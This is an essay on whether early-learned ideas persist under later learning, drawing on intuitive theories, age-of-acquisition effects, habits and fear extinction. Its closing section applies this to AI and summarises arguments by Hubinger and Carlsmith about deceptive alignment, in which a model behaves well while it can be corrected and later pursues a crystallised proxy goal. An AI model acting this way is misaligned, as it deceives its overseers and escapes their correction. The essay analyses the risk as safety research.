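| Takala and colleagues | 173 | 0.11 (0.05 to 0.16) | 0.04 (−0.01 to 0.09) |

An effect of 0.11 would move an average pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 54th, which the evaluators equate with two months of extra progress. The charity that commissioned the trials now recommends the programme for science but not for maths, according to the Education Endowment Foundation's *Stop and Think* page.

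The gain in science looks real, but it isn't clear that better inhibition produced it. Roy and colleagues found no improvement on a general test of inhibition, but the test was timed, which discouraged the pausing that the programme teaches. Takala and colleagues tried to measure whether pupils answered less impulsively and held fewer misconceptions, but their tests were too unreliable to tell.

In the first trial, some classes used a similar computer programme about social skills. Pupils who used Stop and Think did better than these classes in both subjects, so the novelty of a computer game can't explain the results. But the social-skills classes didn't get the extra science questions. In the second trial, each session included about six minutes of science, which gave pupils almost three hours of practice on common misconceptions in total. They could have learned some science from the questions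 themselves. The maths results fit this explanation, since some teachers and pupils thought the maths questions were too easy, and pupils learn little from questions they can already answer. To find out whether the pausing matters, a trial would have to give other classes the same questions without the training to pause.

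## Is it early learning that survives, or something else?

The response lag shows only that adults find some statements harder than others. It doesn't show that the idea competing with science is left over from childhood, which is an assumption made in research on suppression and competition. "Oaks are alive" might be hard because people seldom use those words together, because "alive" has a looser meaning in everyday speech, or because people know a few separate facts that clash. Even if an old theory is responsible, it may have lasted for reasons that have little to do with its age.

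### Words that seldom go together

Asked what cows drink, many people answer "milk" because the words "cow" and "milk" so often go together, not because they have an intuitive theory in which cows drink milk. Perhaps word association also explains why adults are slow to agree that oaks are alive, simply because they talk about living animals more than living trees.

In *Competing Explanations of Competing Explanations*, Shtulman and Legare (2020) compared this explanation with the idea that an early theory survives. They had 134 undergraduates each judge 400 statements about life and matter, such as "bacteria have DNA" and "air contains atoms". As in earlier experiments, the students were slower and less accurate when science and intuition disagreed. They then looked at what made some statements harder than others.

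To measure word association, they searched a database of millions of published documents. Of the 14,218 documents that mentioned crocodiles, 196 (about 1.4%) also contained the word "alive". To measure how well each thing fitted the intuitive theory, they asked the students for ratings from 1 to 5. For statements about life, the students rated whether the thing moves on its own, has goals and senses its surroundings. For statements about matter, the students rated whether people can see, feel and lift it.

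High scores on either measure should tempt people to answer "true", which helps with crocodiles and hurts with fire. These are some of the results for "alive":

| Thing | Really alive? | Correct answers | Average time (seconds) | Theory rating | Documents that also contain "alive" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crocodiles | Yes | 100% | 0.75 | 4.8 | 1.38% |
| Petunias | Yes | 89% | 1.06 | 3.5 | 0.76% |
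| Grass | Yes | 88% | 0.82 | 2.8 | 0.52% |
| Tables | No | 100% | 0.90 | 1.1 | 0.18% |
| Comets | No | 86% | 1.05 | 2.0 | 0.45% |
| Fire | No | 77% | 1.19 | 2.2 | 0.61% |

Across all the statements, the theory ratings explained 35% of the variation in accuracy and 26% of the variation in speed. Word association explained 10% and 5%. The figures hardly changed when Shtulman and Legare held the other measure constant, so the two measures explained mostly different variation.

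The 5% may be an overestimate. The researchers calculated each correlation from only 40 statements, and with that few, two unrelated measures will appear to share about 1/39 of their variation, or 2.6%, on average by chance. Word association, at least as they measured it, had very little to do with how fast the students answered.

Word association might have explained more of the variation in accuracy if it had been measured better. The documents came from professional writers, while the ratings came from the same group of students who judged the statements. On average, only 2.1% of the documents that mentioned a thing also contained the other word, which left little room for differences between statements. If the counts captured only 30% of the real variation in how strongly people associate the words, an influence that explained a third of the variation in accuracy would appear to explain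 only 10%. Shtulman and Legare acknowledge most of these weaknesses but expect theory ratings to predict accuracy better than even improved measures of association would.

Students gave petunias 3.6 and oaks 3.5 for moving on their own, but fire only 3.4 and comets 3.1. Someone using the childhood theory should rate fire and comets well above the plants. The students probably drew on what they knew about plants, such as the fact that they grow and turn towards light, so the ratings partly measure adult biology. They may also measure how typical a living thing seems. People are quicker to agree that a robin is a bird than that a penguin is, and we don't explain this by saying that they once had a theory that excluded penguins. People may likewise be slow to judge that an oak is alive because it seems a less typical living thing.

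Experiments with pictures are better evidence against word association, because there is no odd sentence to slow people down. In *Tensions Between Science and Intuition in School-Age Children*, Young, Geddes and colleagues describe experiments in which adults looked at two balls, one wooden and one lead, and judged which was more likely to float. They took longer when the wooden ball was large and the lead one small than when the balls were the same size. Still, they might have hesitated because they associate large things with heavy ones, which is a much simpler idea than a theory of matter.

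Familiarity doesn't explain much either. Some of the counterintuitive statements in Shtulman and Legare's experiment were about algae and spores, which students rarely think about. But others were about air, clouds, smoke and shadows, which are at least as familiar as the pelicans and dumbbells in the intuitive statements.

Association may matter more when people have to hurry. Shtulman and Legare describe an experiment by Bright and Feeney, who asked people how well a fact about one kind of animal supports the same conclusion about another. Under time pressure, people's answers depended more on how strongly they associated the two animals than on whether the animals belonged to the same biological group, and without it, the reverse was true. Since Shtulman and Legare set no deadline, their results may not apply to the experiments in which people had 3.2 seconds to judge explanations of nature.

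### Everyday meanings of "weight" and "alive"

A person who hesitates over "air has weight" may be working out what the statement means. In everyday speech, something has weight if you can feel it pressing down, but in physics weight is the force of gravity on an object, and air has it too. "Alive" is also ambiguous, since people say that a fire is still alive when they mean that it hasn't gone out. If ambiguity causes the lag, the adults may not doubt the facts.

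Shtulman and Legare give three reasons for rejecting this explanation. Scientists still show the lag after a lifetime of using the scientific meanings. Tutorials make people more accurate but don't remove the lag. Signs of conflict also appear in brain scans, and in children and people with Alzheimer's disease, even though these two groups are less likely to realise they have two ways of thinking about something.

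These reasons are weaker than they look. A physicist who uses the technical meaning of "weight" at work still uses the everyday one when packing a suitcase. A tutorial could make students more accurate by telling them which meaning the researchers intend, while the other meaning still comes to mind and slows them down.

A better test uses properties that have no everyday meaning. If people are slower to agree that air contains atoms than that bricks do, an everyday sense of "contains atoms" can't be the reason, because there isn't one. Shtulman and Legare included this property and others like it, such as having a molecular structure. But they reported the lag for each domain (life and matter) as a whole, so we can't tell whether it was smaller for the technical properties than for "has weight", though they could check this with their existing data.

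Ambiguity and coexistence may also overlap. Adults might keep the childhood meaning of "alive" that Carey described, using it in everyday life, and add a scientific meaning for biology. They would then have two concepts of life, much as the coexistence view claims. The remaining disagreement would be whether the older concept causes errors or is just another legitimate meaning of the word.

### Theories or separate beliefs

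Perhaps people have no theory and know facts that clash, for example that the sun crosses the sky and that the Earth goes round the sun. This could explain a lag for well-known cases, but students also wrongly called geysers alive 12% of the time. Few of them can have had an opinion about geysers before, so they must have been applying a more general idea or comparing geysers with things they knew to be alive.

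A general idea such as "living things move by themselves" is still a single belief, whereas an intuitive theory links several. In the students' ratings, things that scored high for movement also scored high for goals and senses. But animals have all three traits, so this pattern doesn't show that the students' beliefs about the traits depend on one another.

Redish and Smith propose that students often put an answer together on the spot. For example, students find it hard to believe that a mosquito hitting a car's windscreen pushes on the car as hard as the car pushes on the mosquito. They don't need a theory of collisions to doubt this. They know that the collision squashes the mosquito and barely affects the car, and they expect a big effect to come from a big force. Both the observation and the expectation are useful, and students will keep them after any physics course. If they combine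 them in the same way each time, they will keep making the same mistake, and we could easily take it for an old theory.

We can't tell from the lag which of these explanations is right. The lag seems to depend on something more general than particular words or memorised facts, but that could be a childhood theory, a few reusable ideas or a sense of what typical living things and objects are like.

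### Four reasons why an old idea might last

If an early idea does survive, whether or not we call it a theory, there are at least four possible explanations. They predict different outcomes if circumstances change.

| Why the idea lasts | What should weaken it |
|---|---|
| People learned it before the alternative | Very little, once they have learned it well |
| Speech and experience keep reinforcing it | Years without hearing or seeing things that fit it |
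| It is still useful | An alternative that is just as convenient |
| Perception keeps suggesting it | A change in how things look or feel, but not more knowledge |

Shtulman and Harrington's point about sunrises and warm coats is an argument that everyday language reinforces intuitive theories. Shtulman and Legare think intuitive theories also keep such language in use, and that people still say "sunrise" because they still have an intuitive model in which the sun moves. They contrast it with "phlogiston", a substance that chemists once thought escaped from burning things, and "miasma", the bad air that doctors once blamed for disease. These words fell out of use because they don't match any common intuitive theory. But "sunrise" may have survived just because the sun still looks as if it rises, and astronomers need a word for that too.

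Shtulman and Lombrozo prefer the explanation that intuitive theories survive because they are still useful, so people have no reason to stop using them. Movement is a quick and fairly reliable guide to whether an animal is alive, and someone choosing a coat only needs to know that it will keep them warm.

Perception could cause a lag even in someone who never had the childhood theory. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, arrowheads at the ends of two equally long lines make them look unequal, even after you measure them. Similarly, the sun may still look as if it moves around the Earth to people who know it doesn't. If so, the lag doesn't require anything to survive from childhood, because people see the misleading motion every day. But perception can't explain the lag for fractions, because no illusion makes 1/30 look larger than 1/13. People are probably misled by the rule that 30 is more than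 13, which they learned early and still use correctly every day.

If an idea persists because it is reinforced or useful, people are still training it, and its age may hardly matter. Suppose someone uses an everyday idea ten times a day from age 4 and the scientific alternative once a day from age 10. By age 20, they have used the everyday idea about 58,400 times and the scientific one 3,650 times, a ratio of 16 to 1. If they had learned both at 10, the ratio would still be 10 to 1. The numbers are invented, but they show how a difference in daily use can matter more than a six-year head start.

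Some evidence suggests that practice with the later theory helps. Shtulman and Legare found that students who had taken more science and mathematics courses were slightly faster on counterintuitive statements about both life and matter (correlations of about 0.2), but no faster on intuitive ones. The courses may have strengthened the scientific ideas, or students who already found those ideas easy may have taken more courses.

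### Words that people learned early

Psychologists have studied the effects of learning order more directly with words. Carroll and White reported in 1973 that people name a pictured object faster if they learned its name earlier in life. *Age-of-Acquisition Effects* (Elsherif, Preece and Catling, 2023) reviews the research since then and concludes that people process early words faster and more accurately than late ones. Early words are also more resistant to forgetting and brain damage. In the 1960s, Rochford and Williams found that people with aphasia, a loss of language after brain damage, had the most trouble producing the words that children learn late.

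People also use many early words more often, so the effect of learning a word early is hard to separate from the effect of seeing it often. Zevin and Seidenberg (2002), in *Age of Acquisition Effects in Word Reading and Other Tasks*, argued that earlier researchers had not properly allowed for this, because they counted how often words appear in texts for adults and so missed years of childhood exposure. They instead used a count that included schoolbooks to analyze 528 words in three large sets of data on reading speed. After they also accounted for length, familiarity and other properties of the words, age of acquisition explained at most 0.34% of the variation in speed. When they left out the texts for younger readers, age of acquisition explained more. The apparent effect of learning a word early was therefore at least partly an effect of having seen it more often in total.

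Other researchers still find an effect of age. Elsherif and colleagues describe a study by Kuperman and others, who collected age-of-acquisition ratings for 30,000 English words. After allowing for word length, frequency and similarity to other words, the researchers found that age of acquisition explained 4% of the variation in how fast people recognised words and 10% of the variation in accuracy.

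The effect also depends on the task. *Age-of-acquisition affects object recognition and compound word identification* cites experiments in which the effect was larger when people named pictures than when they read the same names aloud. Unlike a picture, a written word gives clues to its sound. The effect also extends beyond words learned in early childhood. In *Age of Acquisition Effects on Word Processing for Chinese Native Learners’ English*, native speakers of Chinese responded faster to the English words they had learned earlier. This suggests that the effect comes from the order of learning rather than something special about a young brain, though the learners had also had longer to practise those words.

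### A network in which early items kept their advantage

Researchers can control exactly how often a neural network is trained on each item. Ellis and Lambon Ralph (2000), in *Age of acquisition effects in adult lexical processing reflect loss of plasticity*, used this control to test whether the order of learning matters in itself. They trained a network on one set of patterns and later added a second set, while continuing to train it on the first.

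In the task Zevin and Seidenberg describe, the network had 100 input units, 50 units in the middle and 100 output units. Each input pattern switched on a random 20% of the input units, and the network had to copy the pattern to the output with 10% of the units changed. At the end of training, the network made smaller errors on the early patterns than on the late ones, even when it had been trained on the late patterns far more often in total.

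The reason lies in how such a network learns. Each unit has an activation *a* between 0 and 1, and the change that training makes to the unit's weights is proportional to

error × *a*(1 − *a*)

At the start, the weights are small and random, so most activations are near 0.5 and *a*(1 − *a*) is about 0.25. Learning the early patterns pushes many units close to 0 or 1. At 0.99, *a*(1 − *a*) is about 0.01, so the same error changes the weights 25 times less. If a late pattern requires that unit to be off, the correction is tiny even though the error is large. Researchers call this a loss of plasticity. Ellis and Lambon Ralph found that the trained network distinguished the late patterns from one another less well than the early ones.

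The early patterns kept their advantage only because the network continued training on them alongside the new ones, which is called interleaved practice. When training on old items stops, a network can lose them completely as it learns new ones. In *The stability-plasticity dilemma*, Mermillod, Bugaiska and Bonin (2013) treat this catastrophic forgetting as the opposite extreme from entrenchment, in which early learning makes later learning difficult. Zevin and Seidenberg saw a mild version of this forgetting when their network began to unlearn some early words as those words became rare, though a few extra presentations stopped the decline. Being first helped items that stayed in training, so these simulations don't show that an idea can survive just because it came first.

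The advantage also seems to depend on the loss of plasticity. Mermillod and other colleagues added 0.1 to *a*(1 − *a*), so that a unit at 0.99 could still change about 11 times as fast as before. The difference between early and late items disappeared, then came back when they removed the 0.1. Ellis and Lambon Ralph had tried a similar change and still found an advantage for early items. Mermillod and colleagues think the number of patterns or the size of the training set might explain the disagreement. Many modern networks use other kinds of unit, so they don't necessarily lose plasticity in this way.

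Zevin and Seidenberg identified another condition by training a network to pronounce 2,891 English words. They showed it some words often at the start and rarely at the end, and others the reverse, but each word in both groups appeared just under 200 times in total. The network did better on the early words at first, but by the end its average error was the same for both groups. Late words caught up even when they had odd spellings, such as "beige" and "phlegm".

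They then trained a smaller network on two word lists that had no letters or sounds in common in the same position. One list had words like "cog" and "hop", and the other had words like "bad" and "pane". This time the early list kept an advantage, with a final error of 0.74 against 1.13 for the late list. When they rearranged the same words so that the lists shared letters and sounds, the advantage disappeared, and the network needed about 52 presentations to learn a late word, compared with 262 for an early one.

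The order of learning therefore mattered when early learning did not help later learning, as when the link between input and output is arbitrary. When early and later learning shared a structure, early learning made later learning faster and the early advantage disappeared. Elsherif and colleagues add that a later model, given new words gradually as children are, showed some advantage for early words even with English spelling, though the advantage was greater where the link was arbitrary.

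Some items may also be learned early because they are easy. In *The Early Word Catches the Weights*, Smith, Cottrell and Anderson gave their network all 200 patterns from the start. The patterns it learned first still ended with the smallest errors, and they tended to be the ones most similar to the rest. The same may be true of children's first theories. If the idea that living things move fits most of what a child sees, it might be hard to dislodge no matter when the child formed it.

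None of these networks had to learn a new answer to an old question, as a child does on learning that the sun isn't alive. Their early and late patterns were different inputs, each with its own correct output. Suppose we train a network to answer 1 ("alive") for the sun in nine lessons out of ten and 0 in the tenth, with nothing to distinguish the lessons. If we keep mixing the lessons in this proportion and penalise the square of each error, its answer will settle near 0.9, whichever lesson came first. If a cue such as a classroom marks the tenth lesson, the network can learn to give both answers. The present balance of training may therefore matter more for contradictory beliefs than for separate words.

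### How to separate order from reinforcement

Zevin and Seidenberg's method of fixing the total amount of practice and changing only its timing would also work with people. Researchers could invent a planet on which some stones float, and teach adults two explanations. In one, pale stones float because they contain gas. In the other, warm stones float because heat makes them expand. The explanations agree about stones that are pale and warm or dark and cold, and disagree about the rest. Every group would get 600 practice trials with the colour explanation and 300 with the heat explanation, on this schedule:

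| Group | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour first, then dropped | 600 colour | 300 heat | Unrelated task |
| Colour first, then kept up | 300 colour | 300 heat | 300 colour |
| Colour second | 300 heat | 600 colour | Unrelated task |
| Mixed throughout | 200 colour, 100 heat | 200 colour, 100 heat | 200 colour, 100 heat |

A month later, the researchers would tell everyone that the heat explanation is correct and measure their lag on the stones for which the explanations give different answers. A fifth group that learned only about heat would show whether those stones are harder to judge anyway. For half the people in each group, the researchers would swap the roles of colour and heat, in case one is naturally easier to use.

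If learning about colour first is what matters, people who did so should have a long lag even if they then dropped it, and a longer lag than people who learned about it second. If reinforcement matters more, the group that kept practising it should have the longest lag. People who learned about colour second also practised it more recently, so the advantages of early learning and recent practice could cancel out, giving the two groups similar lags. Comparing them with the mixed group would reveal this, because both should then have a longer lag than the mixed group.

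Pluto offers a natural test over a longer period than a three-week experiment, which can't reproduce years of childhood. Adults who left school before 2006 learned that Pluto was the ninth planet, and astronomers then reclassified it. Nothing in the night sky suggests that Pluto is a planet, and the belief has no practical use. Researchers could compare how long these adults and younger ones take to reject "Pluto is a planet", relative to other false statements about astronomy. An extra delay in the older group would suggest that an early belief can last even when neither perception nor usefulness supports it. The evidence would be limited because people still talk about Pluto's demotion, and its status is a single fact rather than a theory.

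## Do old habits and preferences survive in the same way as old beliefs?

A person can believe a theory of motion without acting on it. A proxy in an AI system affects what the system does, so habits and preferences may be a closer human comparison. A habit is a response that a familiar cue triggers directly, as when a driver in a foreign car reaches for the gear stick with the wrong hand. According to Wood, Mazar and Neal (2021), the cue can be a place, a time of day or the previous action in a sequence, and it can trigger the response even when the person has no goal in mind.

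### Old responses under time pressure

In *Time-dependent competition between goal-directed and habitual response preparation*, Hardwick, Forrence and colleagues (2019) taught 22 people which of four keys to press for each of four unfamiliar symbols. After four days and 4,000 practice trials, the researchers swapped the correct keys for two of the symbols and let people learn the new arrangement at their own pace. People needed about 44 trials to get each symbol right five times in a row. The same people needed about 40 with another set of symbols that they had barely practised before the swap, so four days of practice seemed to have left no habit behind.

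The researchers then used a forced-response method, which controls how long people have to prepare each response. A person hears four evenly spaced tones and must press a key on the fourth. The symbol appears at a random moment up to 1.2 seconds before that tone, so the researchers can see which response people have ready after different amounts of preparation time.

With less than about 0.3 seconds to respond, people could only guess. Between about 0.3 and 0.6 seconds, they often pressed the old key for the swapped symbols. With more time, they mostly pressed the new one. In the first 0.3 seconds after people could do better than guess, old-key presses were 25 percentage points more common for the well-practised symbols than for the barely practised ones. Roberts and colleagues pointed out about the deadline experiments that hurry increases errors of every kind, but someone guessing has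 no reason to favour the old key over the other wrong ones.

Hardwick and colleagues explain the result with a model in which the old response usually becomes ready first and the new one then replaces it. The person makes whichever response is ready when the tone sounds. Leaving guesses aside, the chance of an old response at time *t* is:

P(old response ready by *t*) × P(new response not ready by *t*)

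Suppose that after 0.45 seconds the old response is ready on 80% of trials and the new one on 40%. If people make the old response only when the new one isn't ready, they will make it on 0.8 × 0.6 = 48% of trials. If by 0.8 seconds the old response is always ready and the new one is ready on 98% of trials, they will make the old response on only 2%. People could therefore have a habit that almost never shows in their behaviour.

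Another 14 people practised for 20 days, or 20,000 trials, and under time pressure they pressed the old key even more often than people who had practised for four days. This could happen without the habit becoming harder to override, because practice may make the old response ready sooner. For example, suppose practice raises the share of trials on which the old response is ready at 0.45 seconds from 80% to 95%. Old responses would then rise from 48% to 57%, even if the new response took as long to prepare as before. In the experiment, the new response was not reliably slower after 20 days of practice than after four.

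People learned the old arrangement first, but they had also practised it far more than the new one, so either the order or the practice could explain the habit. The barely practised symbols help to separate these explanations. People also learned an old key for those symbols before a new one, but the old key did not come back under time pressure. Coming first was not enough to produce a habit without a lot of practice. The experiment also covers only a few days. People learned the new arrangement and took the speeded test in the same session, so we don't know whether the old response would survive years of doing something else.

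*Does time pressure reveal habits?* (Rafei, Suddell and colleagues, 2026) lists several replications and adds another, with 28 people and 1,440 practice trials over six sessions. When people had 0.2 to 0.5 seconds to prepare, they were right on 89% of trials where the correct response had stayed the same and 64% of trials where it had changed. This 25-point gap shrank to about 8 points when they had more than 1.1 seconds.

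Old responses can also intrude when the experimenter doesn't control when people respond. In *Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits* (Oh and Collins, 2025), people moved a figure through a small maze, using different keys for different positions. Some keys changed when the figure was blue instead of orange. People who had practised the orange arrangement for 600 trials slipped back into it more than people who had practised for 200, but mainly in the first second and a half of each response period. They could press again and usually corrected themselves. The orange arrangement was still correct on some test trials, so people had good reason to keep both arrangements in mind.

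Something like the response lag appears with habits too. *The evaluation of devaluation* (2026) describes an experiment by Martínez-López and colleagues in which people with more practice at the old responses took longer to produce the new ones, even when they got them right.

### Changing the goal instead of the key

Someone who presses the old key still has the goal of answering correctly. Psychologists use outcome devaluation to test whether an action depends on a goal. They teach a person or animal to do something for a reward, make the reward worthless, and see whether the action continues. If it does, they usually call the action a habit.

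Rafei and colleagues gave 29 other people the same training as in their key-swapping experiment. Participants played a character called Sam, who liked nature and meeting people, and learned how to contact organisations that offered one or the other. The researchers then told them that Sam was bored with one of these, such as nature, and that they would lose points for responding to organisations that offered it. Even with 0.2 to 0.5 seconds to prepare, participants held back on about 83% of trials with those organisations. The researchers also calculated an index of habit that allows for how often people failed to respond at all. When people had more time to prepare, the index fell by 3 to 6 points in this experiment and by 32 to 41 points in the key-swapping one.

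The earlier paper *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) had also reported five failed attempts to make people more habitual by training them for longer. In one of the experiments, people made almost no responses for the devalued reward when the instructions were explicit, whether they had trained for one day or three.

Doing nothing may be easier than choosing a different key, so the difference between the two tests may not mean that people update their goals more easily than their responses. Participants in Rafei and colleagues' experiment also became worse at remembering which organisation offered what (their scores fell from 93% to 79%), so some of their apparent habits may have been mistakes about the outcome. If people had kept responding for a worthless reward, that would have been evidence that an old response had survived, not an old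 goal.

### Fear that returns after it has stopped

Research on conditioning provides better evidence about long-term storage. A rat that hears a tone before each of several shocks soon learns to freeze at the tone. If the tone then comes repeatedly without a shock, the rat stops freezing, a change psychologists call extinction.

The simplest explanation is that the rat unlearns the link. In a basic version of the Rescorla–Wagner model, a standard theory of conditioning, each tone changes the strength *V* of the link by

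*α*(*λ* − *V*)

where *λ* is 1 if a shock follows and 0 if not, and *α* is the speed of learning. With *α* = 0.3, a link of strength 1 falls to 0.7 after one tone without a shock, to 0.49 after two and to about 0.03 after ten. The link has almost gone, and only more pairings of tone and shock can restore it.

Researchers now widely agree this prediction is wrong, according to *The computational nature of memory modification* (2017). Fear can return simply because time has passed (spontaneous recovery), because the animal goes back to where it first learned the fear (renewal), or because it receives a shock without the tone (reinstatement). Bouton, Westbrook and colleagues, in *Contextual and Temporal Modulation of Extinction*, add that animals relearn an extinguished response quickly.

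Bouton, in *Context, Ambiguity, and Unlearning*, concludes that extinction is new learning that the animal stores along with the old. After extinction, a tone previously paired with shock works like an ambiguous word, and the context determines whether it means "shock" or "no shock" to the rat.

If a rat's fear comes back after a month without any tones or shocks, some of the original learning must have survived. A response lag is weaker evidence of storage. Fast relearning is also weaker evidence than the fear's return, because the animal is being trained again and may have become better at learning about tones.

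Extinction also gives some support to the idea that earlier learning has an advantage. Fear can return in a place where the animal has experienced neither the original training nor the extinction. If both lessons were equally tied to the places where the animal learned them, a new place shouldn't favour either, so the later lesson seems to depend more on its context. But the earlier lesson is also about danger and the later one about safety, and an animal that is unsure has good reason to assume danger.

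### Weakening the original learning

Some extinction procedures seem to do more than add a new memory alongside the old one. In *Gradual extinction prevents the return of fear*, Gershman, Jones and colleagues (2013) reasoned that when shocks stop abruptly, a rat concludes that the situation has changed and starts a new memory. If the shocks tailed off, the rat might keep revising the old one. Every rat heard 24 tones during extinction, the last nine without shocks. One group got no shocks at all, one got five shocks that became less and less frequent, and one got five that became more and more frequent. The table shows how much of each tone the rats spent frozen in two experiments.

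| Shocks during extinction | End of extinction, then 30 days later | End of extinction, then after two reminder shocks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24%, then 28% | 13%, then 54% |
| Less and less frequent | 30%, then 22% | 26%, then 32% |
| More and more frequent | 27%, then 34% | 23%, then 56% |

Fear returned much less in the rats whose shocks had tailed off, and the number of shocks can't explain this because the third group got just as many. The difference was large after reminder shocks but small after 30 days. The explanation also doesn't fit well with a result that Gershman, Jones and colleagues (2021) reported in a correction. Both groups that received shocks during extinction were more afraid the next day than at the end of extinction, but the group without shocks was not.

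Results in people are mixed. Shiban, Wittmann and colleagues (2015) used blasts of air instead of shocks with 31 people and reported in *Gradual extinction reduces reinstatement* that gradual extinction helped. A later experiment, reported in *The effect of gradual extinction training* (2024), was inconclusive because people in the gradual group were still responding to the signal when extinction ended.

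Jeong, Zsembik and colleagues (2026), in *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning*, make the bolder claim that a memory can be erased. They trained mice with two tones, A and B, each followed by sugar water half the time, and the mice learned to lick when they heard either one. One group then heard tone A repeatedly without sugar water. A second group did too, but between those trials it also heard tone B, which was still followed by sugar water half the time. Both groups stopped licking for tone A. The researchers then played tone B without sugar water until the mice stopped licking for it as well, and restored the original rule. The first group started licking for tone A again within a few trials. The second group took as long as it had the first time, and 40% of its mice never relearned.

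The researchers think that mice store how often a reward has followed the tone in a backward form: when a reward comes, how often did this tone come before it? The mice then work out what to expect from Bayes' rule:

P(reward | tone) = P(tone | reward) × P(reward) / P(tone)

When all rewards stop, P(reward) falls to zero, and so does the expectation of reward. But the mice update P(tone | reward) only when they get a reward, so that stays unchanged, and the old expectation returns when rewards do. The stored link weakens only if the mice get rewards that tone A didn't precede. In another test, mice heard tone A without sugar for five days, then spent days hearing only tone B, with sugar. They too were slow to relearn tone A, though they had stopped responding to it days before the tone B rewards began.

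"Erasure" may be too strong a word. A mouse with no memory of tone A should relearn it as quickly as it first learned it, so the mice that never relearned may also have learned something else, such as to expect tone A to be useless when sugar is available from another source. Either way, the experiment is good evidence that what happens to the old learning depends on how the later training is arranged, not only on its amount.

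Another procedure is to briefly remind the animal of the signal within the hour before extinction. *The Basolateral Amygdala* (2023), a review of the brain mechanisms of fear, describes a lasting reduction in fear after this procedure. But *Investigating the efficacy of the reminder-extinction procedure to disrupt contextual threat memories* (2020) reports a virtual-reality experiment with people in which fear returned equally with and without the reminder.

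### Two attitudes to the same thing

Preferences are closer to motivation than key presses are. Wilson, Lindsey and Schooler (2000) proposed that when people change their minds about whether they like something, the new attitude can override the old one without replacing it. The person then has dual attitudes, a new explicit one and an old one that comes to mind automatically. They express the new attitude only if they have enough mental capacity to retrieve it and it overrides the old one. Wilson and colleagues suggest that researchers who relied on questionnaires may have overestimated how easily attitudes change.

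Much of the evidence comes from implicit measures, in which researchers infer people's attitudes from how they perform a task instead of asking them. Suppose someone grew up disgusted by snails and now enjoys eating them. In one common type of test, they sort pictures and words by pressing one of two keys. If they are slower when snails share a key with pleasant words than with unpleasant ones, a researcher may infer that they still have a negative attitude toward snails.

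The main criticism is that a person can show the difference in speed without having a second attitude. They may know that many people find snails disgusting. Or they may have one mixed attitude that affects both measures, while a questionnaire gives them time to consider their reasons and the impression they want to make. As with "oaks are alive", a delay alone doesn't show that something older has survived. The same person can also get quite a different score on these tests a few weeks later.

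*Of Two Minds* (2006) provides some evidence that the two measures reflect different kinds of learning. People read descriptions of someone's behaviour while words flashed up too briefly to notice. When the descriptions were favourable and the words unfavourable, or the reverse, people's explicit attitudes matched the descriptions and their implicit attitudes matched the words. But the implicit attitudes changed when the flashed words changed. They seem to have depended on which things people had repeatedly seen together, and the experiment gives no reason to think that an old implicit attitude would last if the pairings stopped.

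### What a surviving goal would look like

It isn't clear in any of these cases that an old goal has survived. Hardwick's participants wanted to press the correct key both before and after the swap, so only an old response came back. Extinction doesn't change the goal either. A rat dislikes shocks throughout the experiment and learns when to expect them. When its fear response returns, so does an old expectation, which makes extinction closer to the research on beliefs than it first appears. An automatic dislike of snails is an evaluation that could influence what someone chooses to eat, but a slow key press doesn't show that they are trying to avoid snails.

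A goal differs from a habitual response because a person with a goal will find new ways to reach it. Researchers could test for this by teaching people to collect blue tokens in a maze for several days, then paying them only for red ones until they reliably ignored the blue. They would then give people very little time to choose a direction in a new maze, where the old key presses led to a dead end and the blue tokens lay along an unpractised route. Repeating the old key presses would show a habit. If the trained group took the new route to the blue tokens more often than people who had never collected blue ones, the old goal itself would have come back.

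## Why might early proxies in AI follow the human pattern, and why might they not?

Whether an old goal can survive in a trained network matters because the model might hide it. Suppose a model formed an unintended goal early in training, and later came to understand what its engineers intended and how training changes it. It could then do what the engineers wanted for as long as they could correct it, and pursue its own goal afterwards. Researchers call this deceptive alignment or scheming. Good behaviour in training wouldn't rule it out, just as a correct answer on a physics test doesn't rule out a surviving belief in impetus.

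### What later training could do to a proxy

*How likely is deceptive alignment?* (2022), by the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger, describes how this could happen. Early in training, a model picks up a "mountain of proxies", such as running right to reach a coin. Hubinger then assumes that engineers vary the training so thoroughly that no imperfect proxy keeps working, and that a model can do well only by understanding what the engineers want. A model could do this in at least three ways.

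| What later training does to the proxies | What the finished model pursues |
|---|---|
| Corrects them until they match the intended goal | The intended goal |
| Replaces them with a link to the model's knowledge of what the engineers want | Whatever that link picks out |
| Turns them into long-term goals | The old proxies, while it behaves well in training |

Hubinger doubts that training will perfect a model's proxies before the model understands what its engineers want. Once running to the right works on most levels, a more exact proxy adds little, while learning more about the world still adds a lot. Gradient descent can then improve performance by linking the model's actions to its understanding of what the engineers want. As this link does better than the old proxies, they disappear, much as the replacement view says that a scientific theory replaces an intuitive one. But the link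 has to be to exactly the right thing. A duckling follows the first thing it sees, which is usually its mother but sometimes a person, and learning more about ducks won't correct that mistake.

Hubinger thinks training can turn proxies into long-term goals more easily. Suppose a model pursues gold coins in the current level, and training changes this to gold coins at any time in the future. If the model understands its training, its best plan is now to do whatever the engineers want, so that they leave its goal alone and it can collect coins later. This one small change produces nearly perfect behaviour. A model that pursued stamps would then behave just as well as one that pursued coins, so training no longer pushes the goal to change, and Hubinger describes the proxies as "crystallised".

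In *Scheming AIs* (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith questions whether gradient descent could make that change, because each of its small steps has to improve performance. A model that plans only slightly beyond the current level may gain nothing by pretending, so the first steps towards a long-term goal may bring no improvement. But a model could acquire a long-term goal for other reasons, for instance because engineers want it to work on long projects. Carlsmith estimates about a 25% chance of scheming if engineers use standard methods to train a goal-directed model on long, varied, real-world tasks, and the model is somewhat above human level and understands its situation.

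### Does the order of learning matter?

Early proxies can matter in this way only if what a model learns early affects where it ends up, which Hubinger calls high path dependence. With low path dependence, similar training processes arrive at much the same simple solution, whatever the model learned along the way. Hubinger leaned slightly towards low path dependence but still thought deception likely, because "collect gold coins for ever" is a much simpler goal than everything the engineers want. A model might then end up with a goal it never had early in training. Research on intuitive theories has no bearing on that possibility, because no early proxy would have survived.

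Carlsmith thinks the term "path dependence" conflates several questions. One is whether the result would change if engineers repeated the same training from different random weights. Another is whether it would change if they altered the procedure a little. A third is whether it depends on having to build the model's abilities in a certain order, instead of producing the finished model directly. The answers can differ. Most children seem to go through a stage of judging whether something is alive by whether it moves, so a childhood repeated with small changes would probably produce the same theory. An adult's way of thinking about life could still depend on having formed that theory before learning biology.

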